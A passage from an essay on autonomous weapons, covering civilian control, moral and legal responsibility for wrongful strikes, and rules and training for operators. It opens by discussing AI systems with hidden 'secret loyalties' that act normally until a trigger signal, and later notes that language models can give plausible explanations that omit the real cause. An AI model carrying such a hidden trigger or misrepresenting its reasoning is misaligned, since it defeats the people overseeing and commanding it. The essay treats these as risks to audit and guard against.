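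Secret loyalties also limit the value of understanding. Operators learn from training and experience how a weapon behaves, so they would get no warning if a system behaved normally until it received a particular signal. Even perfect knowledge of the weapon's ordinary error rates would not protect them from this. Specialists who cannot fully explain a network may miss the loyalty as well.

Even a largely automatic force needs people to load and repair the drones and keep the data centres running. These people could refuse without understanding the network, as long as they knew what the drones were about to do. AI specialists can refuse too, as Google's employees did over Project Maven, but the Pentagon found other companies to do the work. Specialists who object only after delivery have even less influence, because their company may no longer be able to access the model, as with Claude.

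The machine itself might also refuse some orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems not to assist with coups, and such training could make a drone reject profile 7 no matter who ordered it. This would restore a check in a force without soldiers, but it would depend on who trains the system and whether anyone could secretly retrain it. They therefore also call for audits for secret loyalties and for giving several independent groups access to powerful AI. Independent access does more than operator training to break up a monopoly on powerful AI, because other groups can test the systems and defend themselves with comparable ones.

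### The case for law and civilian control

Some people would say that this emphasis on understanding is misplaced, because technical knowledge doesn't determine whom a soldier obeys. Officers who understood their weapons very well have led many coups. An army whose specialists refused any order they disliked would also be dangerous, because it could defy an elected government as easily as a would-be dictator. On this view, refusal protects people only when it is based on law, and the important questions are who may give an order, for what purpose, and who can stop them.

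Kant himself relied on constitutions more than on the conscience of soldiers. He argued that citizens will be very cautious if a war requires their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who owns the state risks none of this. Kant illustrates the point with a Bulgarian prince who turned down a Greek emperor's proposal to settle their quarrel by a duel. The prince replied that a smith who has tongs, meaning a ruler who has soldiers, does not pick hot iron out of the fire with bare hands.

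One of Kant's objections would not apply to autonomous weapons, because a state that fights with machines does not have to pay men to kill or be killed. But his argument about consent would be weaker, because citizens who no longer have to fight have one less reason to vote against a war, though they would still have to pay for it and live with any damage the enemy did in return. A democracy with obedient machines could therefore go to war more readily, even if every operator understood them.

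Existing law restricts the use of armed forces at home. Amodei's American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally bars the use of the army to enforce domestic law. He worries that AI could be used to get round such safeguards because so few people are needed to operate it. A court can declare an operation illegal, but someone has to act on the ruling. In a human army, thousands of officers would then have a reason to stop, but if a handful of loyal people control the machines, only they have that reason, and they may ignore it.

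Keeping such a force under civilian control would therefore require putting other people back into the chain of command. Amodei suggests more direct oversight, perhaps involving branches of government other than the executive. For instance, drones could be locked so that they would operate inside the country only if both the defence ministry and a court had supplied a cryptographic key. The court would need to know where the drones would go, what would trigger them and how long they would be active, but not how the network recognises a crowd. It would also need inspectors with the engineering knowledge to confirm that the lock worked and that nobody had built a way round it.

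Law and understanding would then depend on each other, but the inspectors would need to know the most, and they would have to be independent of the people giving the orders. The main drawback is delay, which could be fatal under missile attack, as the Patriot crews' approval rule showed. A government could require the second key only for operations against people on its own territory, where waiting an hour for a judge is rarely as dangerous as letting a few people send in the drones unchecked.

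## Answering for what the weapon did

A soldier who carries out an order and kills the wrong people may say afterwards that they didn't know how the weapon worked. Whether that is a good excuse, or the soldier was at fault for not knowing, depends largely on what the soldier could have found out and whose job it was to find out.

### When ignorance excuses

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew well enough what they were doing. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, applies much the same conditions to autonomous weapons. People are not responsible if someone coerced them, if they could not have foreseen the outcome, or if circumstances beyond their control left them unable to make the decision.

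Ignorance is not always an excuse. If it were, people could avoid blame by being careless. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has an excuse, but a nurse who never looked at a correct label does not, even though neither knew what was in the syringe. The second nurse could and should have known, because reading labels is part of the job. The first could perhaps have sent the bottle to a laboratory, but nobody expects nurses to do that.

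An operator who has never heard of a detector's weakness is usually more like the first nurse, because finding the weakness would take thousands of test pictures and testing is someone else's job. The operator is closer to the second nurse if a card in the vehicle described the weakness.

Some philosophers, among them Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, would excuse far more people. They argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to a time when the person knowingly neglected to find out. Most people who fail to ask a question never thought of it. On this view, operators who have learned only which buttons to press would almost always be blameless, since they know too little to realize there is anything to ask.

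The usual reply is that people take on duties with a role. We blame a nurse who forgets to read a label, even though the nurse never decided to skip it. This is fair because nursing schools teach students to read labels. If an armed force never tells its operators what to check, most of the blame for their not checking belongs to whoever designed the training.

### What criminal law requires

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a defendant is not guilty if a mistake about the facts meant they lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. Attacking civilians is a war crime under the statute only if the attacker intended to attack civilians. An operator who honestly mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier does not intend to attack civilians, even if a more careful person would have noticed the children.

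Courts also judge people by the facts as they appeared at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they didn't come. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary.

In a more recent case, an American aircraft attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The crew was supposed to hit a similarly shaped building nearby that Taliban fighters occupied. About 40 civilians died, according to *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019). The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them, on the grounds that nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

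Commanders have wider duties under Additional Protocol I, which requires them to prevent breaches of the law by people under their command and to make sure those people know their obligations. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if he or she failed to take reasonable steps against them. *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) discusses elements of this doctrine, including whether the commander "knew" or "should have known". The doctrine does not fit machines well, because a weapon cannot commit a crime as a soldier can.

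*Command Responsibility* (2021) nonetheless proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. It considers the phrase's ambiguity useful to diplomats but of little value in a legal obligation. Lawyers can also judge the commander's own decision to use the weapon against what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, argues that this test still applies when algorithms help select targets. A reasonable commander would presumably want to know what the weapon tends to mistake for a target.

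It may be hard to prove that anyone fell short of that standard. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that opaque and unpredictable software makes it very difficult to show intent or negligence by developers, commanders or users. Operators also have an incentive to learn little about a weapon, because that makes it harder to convict them of intending what it did. But under Additional Protocol I, the state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

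### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), ties it directly to responsibility. The paper extends Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral agency, on which Schwarz also relies, from the mind of one person to a group of people and machines, and sets out two conditions that a system must meet.

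The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts they depend on, were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the software had learned to look for snow. It gave correct answers on similar pictures but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that responds to mud instead of tanks fails in the same way. Its commander wants to destroy tanks, but it will also fire at a tractor standing in the mud.

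The relevant reasons can belong to designers, commanders or lawmakers instead of the operator, and they can be bad. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider this attack controlled and the commander plainly guilty.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

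- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The name comes from an older idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace responsibility to that person instead.

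Tracing creates duties before anything goes wrong. An airline pilot whose aircraft avoids collisions automatically has to check beforehand, or rely on others to check, that the system will let the pilot act properly in an emergency. Designers must make such checks reasonably easy. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the aim is to have people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

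### Control with an ignorant operator

Tracing requires understanding from only one person, so an operator who knows only which buttons to press can be part of a system under meaningful human control. This is a strength of the account when the people with the knowledge are well placed to use it. On the Hiroshima bomber, Parsons understood the bomb and had the authority to withhold it, so teaching the radio operator how it worked would have added little control. Similarly, a sailor's inability to explain the radar of a well-tested anti-ship missile he launched is a poor reason to say that nobody controlled it.

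But Parsons was also on board, knew the target and could stop the attack, none of which is part of the tracing condition. A retired engineer who understands a weapon perfectly and accepts responsibility for it would also meet the condition, if it is taken literally. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, partly close this gap by adding that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The retired engineer has no authority over future attacks, so somebody else must also understand the weapon.

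### A strike for which nobody had all the facts

Suppose an armed force hunts mobile rocket launchers in a valley with drones. A detector on the drone flags possible launchers, and an operator has 40 seconds to approve or reject each strike. One day the operator approves a strike on a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, and the driver dies. Before the strike, three people each knew something important:

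- The engineer knew that the detector mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers when the camera sees them from a low angle. It flags 60 per cent of them from there, but only 1 per cent from above.
- The commander knew that about 10 launchers and 40 pipe lorries were using the valley.
- The operator saw that cloud had forced the drone down, so that it was viewing the lorry almost from the side.

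The engineer had described the problem deep in a test report, but the office that bought the detector passed on only the 1 per cent figure, which came from trials with high-flying drones. If the detector flags 90 per cent of launchers from any angle and never flags other traffic, the facts lead to these conclusions:

| Whose facts are combined | What follows |
|---|---|
| Commander and operator, with the official 1 per cent figure | 9 launchers and 0.4 lorries flagged, so about 96% of flags are right |
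| Engineer and operator | This could be a pipe lorry, if there are any in the valley |
| Engineer and commander | Low-angle flags would be unreliable here, but the plan is to fly high |
| All three | 9 launchers and 24 lorries flagged, so about 27% of flags are right |

The operator has a good excuse, because the label was "launcher", the picture showed long tubes on a lorry, and nothing in the training suggested that the camera angle mattered. The commander's excuse is weaker. A commander who knows that lorries with long tubes pass every day has a particular reason to ask whether the detector can tell them from launchers, and might have learned the answer from one telephone call. The engineer gave a warning but didn't make sure that anyone noticed it. The buying office seems most at fault, because it had the warning and knew that units would rely on its summary.

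No one clearly meets the tracing condition. The engineer understands the detector but assumes its users will take responsibility for using it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the detector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost the same combination and conclude that nobody in it satisfies the condition.

Their wording, though, requires only that people be "in the position to understand". On a generous reading, the commander met this condition because the full report was available on request. That reading makes the condition too easy to satisfy, since almost any commander could in theory obtain almost any document. It would be better to count people as in a position to understand only if they could reasonably have got the knowledge in usable form before deciding.

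If the engineer's warning had reached the commander, the commander could have prevented the death with a single order forbidding strikes on anything that a drone flying below 1,000 metres had flagged as a launcher. The operator would have followed the order without knowing the reason, and the commander would have met the tracing condition. To this extent, an operator's ignorance is compatible with control.

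The order would still fail if a drone at 2,000 metres filmed a distant lorry across the valley, because the drone would be high enough but its camera would again view the lorry from a low angle. The commander is elsewhere, so only the operator can see the picture. An operator who had heard that the detector confuses pipes with launchers *from the side* would have grounds to reject the flag, while one who knew only the height rule would approve it. The tracing condition therefore leaves a gap when circumstances change after the person who understands the detector has stopped watching.

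### Whether this is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by learning machines that nobody can control well enough to be responsible for it. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered who could fairly take the blame:

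- The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people. The more it decides for itself, the less they could have predicted what it would do.
- The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target, and the machine chose it for reasons of its own.
- Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using a weapon is wrong if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes, however accurate it is.

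The strongest reply is that a commander who knowingly releases a weapon nobody can predict is responsible for taking that risk, just as a drunk driver is. Some lawyers go further. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that proper targeting procedures leave no gap in responsibility. In this argument, the commander either uses the weapon where it will behave as intended or is to blame for using it elsewhere.

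That argument only works if commanders can tell the difference. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can obey the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A general who has received misleading answers has not knowingly taken the risk. Devitt suggests that commanders should work through a weapon's likely decisions beforehand, in simulations slowed to human speed, and then sign a directive for its use. Devitt models this directive on the document in which patients state what doctors may do once they can no longer decide for themselves.

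The death in the valley is not a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense. The machine did what an engineer had predicted, and several people were somewhat at fault for not passing the prediction on. A gap would open if careful testing had failed to reveal the problem with low angles. Even then, a user who sets the limits of what Wood calls a "will-extending" weapon is responsible for the known risk of an unknown fault, much as a gunner is responsible for firing shells that sometimes go astray. Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons whose users cannot estimate that risk.

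### How the nearest human takes the blame

Investigators may too readily blame the person nearest to an automated system, even when that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers.

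One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the light's designers had made this mistake very easy to make.

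An inquiry into the death in the valley could easily follow the same pattern. The log records who approved the strike and when. The saved picture shows pipes, which are obvious to anyone who has been told to look for them and has plenty of time. The decision to leave the camera angle out of a summary is much harder to find, and whoever made it may belong to the organisation that runs the inquiry.

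The person closest to an automated system when it fails is sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and deserved some of the blame, but not necessarily all of it. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, yet prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

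### Measuring the operator's share

Two engineers have tried to calculate how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the share of the outcome that the machine's output does not already settle. When the operator makes the final choice, the formula is:

operator's share = *H*(*X* given *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

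*X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. The top of the fraction is how uncertain the choice remains once we know the recommendation, and the bottom is how uncertain it was before.

Suppose a machine recommends "strike" in half of all cases and "hold" in the other half. Before we see the recommendation, the operator's choice is as uncertain as a coin toss, so *H*(*X*) is 1. If the operator always agrees, the recommendation tells us the choice for certain, and the share is 0 / 1 = 0. If the operator disagrees equally often with both recommendations, the results are:

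| How often the operator agrees | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

An operator can make every final decision, with full authority to decide otherwise, and still have a zero share of responsibility if the outcome would be the same with the machine's recommendations carried out automatically. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon, an ideally rational operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. If time pressure is left out, the result is the same whether the human is in the loop or on the loop.

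The share measures how independent an operator's choices are of the machine's recommendations, not how good they are, as the last row of the table shows. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin also agrees with it half the time, and gets a share of 100 per cent. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets zero.

A zero share of the responsibility also doesn't settle whether the operator is to blame. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty and the operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. The signal is wrong about once in 4,000 times, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can check the tank first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750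 shekels if the tank is empty.

Even when the operator believes the tank holds milk, it is empty 99.8 per cent of the time. Flushing it then costs an average of about 11 shekels in spoiled milk, while looking costs about 748 in delay. The sensible operator therefore always obeys the signal and has a share of zero.

The researchers asked five people at the factory about an imaginary case in which the operator obeyed a false signal and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the imaginary colleague had acted mostly correctly. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the finance chief, blamed the colleague. Some said the colleague should have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. But if delay costs 50 shekels a minute, as the figures imply, even a one-minute call after every signal would cost far more than it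 saved. Five answers prove little about people in general, but they are a good example of a moral crumple zone.

Some of the officers who used Lavender may also have had a share close to zero, if they approved nearly every name after 20 seconds. Their position differs morally from that of the cheese maker, who obeyed because checking would have done more harm than good. The officers reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and a wrong name could get someone killed. A low share may therefore mean that the operator had nothing useful to contribute, or that they failed to make a useful contribution.

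In a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, the engineers Douer and Meyer (2023) added a measure that can separate the two. It scores how reasonable a single decision was, given what the person knew when making it. In their example, a system reports a danger, but the user's own observation points strongly the other way, and the combined evidence leaves an 8 per cent chance that the danger is real. The user dismisses the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. The decision still gets the top score for reasonableness because dismissing the warning had by far the better expected result.

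This comes closer to how we normally judge people. But the calculation starts from what the person knew and leaves out what they should have known. The operator in the valley scores well for believing that 96 per cent of flags were right, but an operator who had thrown the warning card away unread would score well too. Someone still has to judge, without a formula, whether the operator's ignorance was excusable.

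### Control spread over many people

Many writers now think it is a mistake to look for control mainly in the operator. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, a Just Security article summarising its author's three-part series in *International Law Studies*, describes control as a chain of human judgements over a weapon's whole life. Designers choose the training data and what the screen displays. Commanders decide where and against what to use the weapon, and arrange training and maintenance. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and end its attacks, but in some ways they have the least control. On this account, commanders must thoroughly understand a weapon's risks but don't need to write code, just as nobody expects them to know the physics of bullets.

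An imaginary case in Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway* supports this view. A drone asks for permission to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. According to the article, asking only whether the operator had control is the wrong question. Somebody had decided long before the flight that the drone could fire if it received no answer, and that decision mattered more than anything the operator did in those seconds.

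The best objection is that when many people share control, it can turn out that nobody has it. GIGA, a German research institute, argues that dividing responsibility among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", because none of them understands or controls the system well enough to be legally culpable. The death in the valley fits this description. Each person did roughly what their job required, but nobody's job required the knowledge that was missing.

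Information also gets lost quickly as people pass it along a chain. If a warning goes through three handovers and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the operator only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Adding more people who each exercise some judgement makes the warning even less likely to arrive.

The objection shows that listing the people who contribute is not enough to establish control. It does not show that one person must know everything, a requirement that would rule out most modern weapons. But someone must be responsible for the handovers of information between contributors. In the valley, a named officer could be required to confirm before the first flight that the commander has been told of the detector's known failures, and that someone has compared them with what is on the roads. It would then be that officer's job to notice if the warning was lost.

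### Whether human decisions are any less opaque

Much of the worry about responsibility assumes that people, unlike machines, can tell us why they did something. Kovite, a lawyer for the American Red Cross and an Army reservist, doubts this. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained their choice by mentioning the box or what their mothers used, never the word pair. In another, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive one, and the researcher then sometimes handed them the wrong photograph. Participants noticed only a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they readily explained why they preferred the woman they had rejected.

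Kovite thinks soldiers are no different. Petrov gave clear reasons for doubting the missile warning, but also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite suspects influenced him more. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had been attacked there every day of the previous week, and probably saw what they expected to see. Kovite argues that if researchers succeed in building AI that can explain its decisions, those decisions may be easier to understand and correct than a soldier's.

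That condition has not been met. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large network reaches its results, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause, much as the students did with the detergent.

A better reply is that holding people responsible has never depended on their insight into their own minds. Investigators ask what a person knew, what they were told and what they did next. In Kovite's account of Kunduz, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person directing the strike from the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That answer assumed what was in doubt, and anyone can see this without knowing what was going on in the person's brain. The person can be asked to justify the answer, and can be disciplined or retrained.

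Kovite's argument does hold for finding causes. Investigators can rerun the detector on the same scene without the pipes, then from a higher angle, and see which change makes the flag disappear. This works even if nobody can explain the network, provided the armed force has kept the picture and the exact version of the software. Investigators have no equivalent test for a soldier, whom they cannot put back into the same moment with one detail changed. Rerunning the detector may therefore be a more reliable guide to why the machine flagged the lorry than any interview could be to why the operator approved the strike, but it cannot show whether someone should have warned the operator.

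## Setting and testing what operators must know

Whether anyone should have warned the operator in the valley depends partly on what the rules required. The United States, Britain and NATO have rules or principles about understanding military AI, and diplomats at the UN have spent three years drafting more. None of these texts sets a test score that an operator must reach before using a weapon, so armed forces must decide for themselves what to teach and how to test it.

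### What the American rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires the interface between people and the weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to show the weapon's status and to offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

An interface can meet this standard even if the operator knows little about the weapon behind it. The label in the valley, "launcher", was clear but wrong. Another part of the directive comes closer to addressing that problem. It calls for training that teaches operators and commanders how the weapon's autonomy functions, what it can do and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This covers behavioural knowledge and part of a working model.

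Senior officials check compliance mainly before a weapon is fielded. Unless an exemption applies, they review it before development and again before fielding, checking, among other things, that training is adequate. These reviews can establish that a training plan exists, but not whether a particular operator can recognize when the system has flagged something wrongly. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions and an oversight working group, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

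In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* called for tighter definitions. CSIS wants a larger change. It discusses treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, with doctrine and training to match. That would matter to Maven's users because the directive concerns weapons and fits awkwardly with software that recommends targets for other people's weapons.

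In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI. The "traceable" principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it. It also calls for auditable data sources and documentation. Much of this is engineering knowledge, which suits programme managers and testers better than soldiers. The department decides whether an operator counts as "relevant personnel".

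### Britain and NATO

The "understanding" principle in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), published by Britain's defence ministry, requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. The ministry accepts that different jobs need different knowledge. Some people may need to know only the general strengths and weaknesses of AI, while others may have to know where not to use a system, how well it performs and how it fails. The ministry concedes that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, and asks for audits that satisfy whoever is accountable for the system.

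This is the most useful of the national texts for judging an operator, because it lists things an examiner could ask about. JSP 936, a 2024 ministry directive, turns the principles into management duties. Defence organisations appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams assess and record ethical risks. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but the principles do not specify to whom. NATO or its member states are to verify and validate the applications. In 2022 NATO set up a review board, which it later asked to develop a certification standard.

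| Rule | Who must understand | Kind of knowledge | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders | Behavioural knowledge, part of a working model, and procedural knowledge of the controls | Senior officials, before development and before fielding |
| US "traceable" principle | "Relevant personnel" | Mostly engineering knowledge | Auditors, using the developers' documentation |
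| British "understanding" principle and JSP 936 | Relevant people, according to their jobs | Behavioural knowledge, including how the system fails | Responsible AI officers and whoever approves the project |
| NATO principles | Not specified | Not specified | NATO or member states, by validating the system |

Most of these requirements use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Some flexibility makes sense, since a clerk whose software orders spare parts needs to know less than a drone operator. But someone has to replace the word with a list of facts and a pass mark for each job. Otherwise, the office that wants the weapon in service can decide that whatever training it has already paid for is appropriate.

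### What the UN text asks of operators

In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) proposed that states ensure people understand what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do in its expected use, and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances. States should do this through testing, including realistic simulations, and by giving operators and the chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions". They should also provide understandable interfaces and take measures against automation bias.

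The group's 2023 report had already asked for adequate training of operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January consultation objected because the draft only recommended testing and training rather than requiring them.

The wording became weaker in September. On the 3rd, the chair told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood", according to a United Nations transcript. The adopted report kept this change. In the chair's presentation of the report to the preparatory meeting, the requirement was that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to another United Nations transcript.

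The December wording required that people understand the weapon, so an inspector could check compliance by testing operators. A state could arguably meet the September wording by providing a good manual, even if no operator had read it. The chair had a point, since no government can guarantee what a soldier has understood. But governments face the same difficulty with drivers, and they deal with it by refusing a licence to anyone who fails the driving test.

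The chair also adjusted the phrase about the chain of command to cover the personnel who exercise control over the weapon, who may not be the commanders. This helps because training given only to commanders does not reach the people operating the weapon. The same United Nations transcript records worries about what counts as a "realistic" simulation. According to another United Nations transcript, at least one delegation could accept a text without the word but wanted it restored, arguing that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement.

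That delegation also proposed a sensible standard for how much explanation is enough, which was that weapons should be as predictable and explainable as needed to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with the law. By that standard, an operator deciding whether to approve or reject a flag needs only the information that bears on the decision. The December draft omitted the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The July 2026 draft restored them, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. The adopted report left them out again, which Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) criticised.

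In November the review conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" on the last night, while a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped. Jurist reports that the experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference called the decision a "significant step forward". It changes nothing for operators yet, and because the instrument requires consensus, any one of the 128 parties can block a stricter rule on training.

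Even a binding version might miss many operators. The December draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it would exclude the analysts who used Lavender or Maven to recommend targets. Armed forces might not learn more from their suppliers, either. Turkey's delegate stated that the September report does not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of that evening's meeting. But operators most need to know how a weapon errs, and testers can measure that without the code or data.

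### Working out what to teach

An armed force that wants a specific standard can start with the operator's tasks and ask, for each one, which facts would change what the operator does. The standard must include those facts and can leave out the rest. Operators in the valley, for example, must know that pipe lorries look like launchers from the side, because this would change many of their decisions.

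For the operator in the valley, the result might look like this:

| Task | What the operator must know | How an examiner can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject a flag within 40 seconds | From the side, the detector confuses pipe lorries with launchers | Show flags from several angles, including wrong ones |
| Notice when conditions have changed | The official error rate came from trials with high-flying drones | Bring in low cloud halfway through a session and see whether the operator reports it |
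| Cancel a strike | Which control cancels it, and how long before impact it stops working | Order a cancellation against the clock |
| Refuse an unlawful order | What triggers the weapon, and who is in the area | Include an order to attack a target that is plainly civilian |
| Report a mistake | Whom to tell, and which pictures to save | Ask for a report after a wrong flag |

The engineer, the commander and experienced operators have to write this table together, because each knows a different part of it. The table also shows what the operator can leave to others. For instance, the number of launchers in the valley matters most to the commander who decides whether to send the drones.

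### Teaching the failure conditions

The next step is to use pairs of pictures to teach operators when the detector goes wrong. An instructor shows a pipe lorry from above, which the detector handles well, and then the same lorry from the side, which it wrongly flags. The instructor should also explain the cause in one sentence, because people who know how a device works remember its procedures better and can adapt them.

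Operators also need to see plenty of correct flags. If the course shows only mistakes, they may learn to reject everything that looks slightly odd and block good strikes too. The instructor should make clear that the list of known failures is incomplete. Otherwise a well-taught operator could conclude that a flag must be right because it matches none of them.

### Practising on planted mistakes

A simulator can give operators the feedback that real strikes rarely provide. An instructor mixes wrong recommendations with right ones, and after each decision the operator finds out what the object was.

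American airport security already works somewhat like this. Software adds a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. If the screener does, a message explains that it was a test. This keeps screeners alert for objects they might otherwise never see in years of work.

Research on rare targets supports the idea. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2007 study, they found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. A unit could begin each shift with such a burst, though it may not work as well for tired soldiers as it did for volunteers searching pictures.

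Planting mistakes in a live targeting system would be much more dangerous than in a baggage scanner, because the exercise could kill someone if the software failed to remove a false target in time. Testing operators with recorded pictures on a separate system is safer. Some of the planted mistakes should be kinds the course did not cover, because otherwise the test would measure only how well operators remember the course.

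### Retesting after a software update

Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make a system more accurate and still worsen the combined performance of the system and its user. People learn where they can trust a system, and an update may introduce errors in those places.

Suppose the old version of a detector gets 50 out of 1,000 saved pictures wrong, and the new version only 30. Of those 30, 12 are pictures that the old version classified correctly, and all 12 show vehicles under camouflage netting. Operators have learned over months that the detector is good with netting, so they are likely to approve these flags without checking them.

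The remedy starts with running both versions on the same pictures and listing the cases where they differ. Operators then need a short lesson about netting and a test that includes it, though a note may be enough if the versions differ only on a few unimportant pictures. The American directive requires software to be retested after changes to make sure safety features still work. Operators should be retested too, because part of what they know may now be false.

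Retesting operators after software updates is difficult for armed forces that update often. If a retest takes a day and a new version arrives every week, operators would spend a fifth of their working time being retested. Commanders can delay minor updates and release them together, but then soldiers use a version with known faults for longer. An urgent repair, such as one to counter a new enemy decoy, may have to go out with only a warning instead of a retest.

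### Existing courses and AI officers

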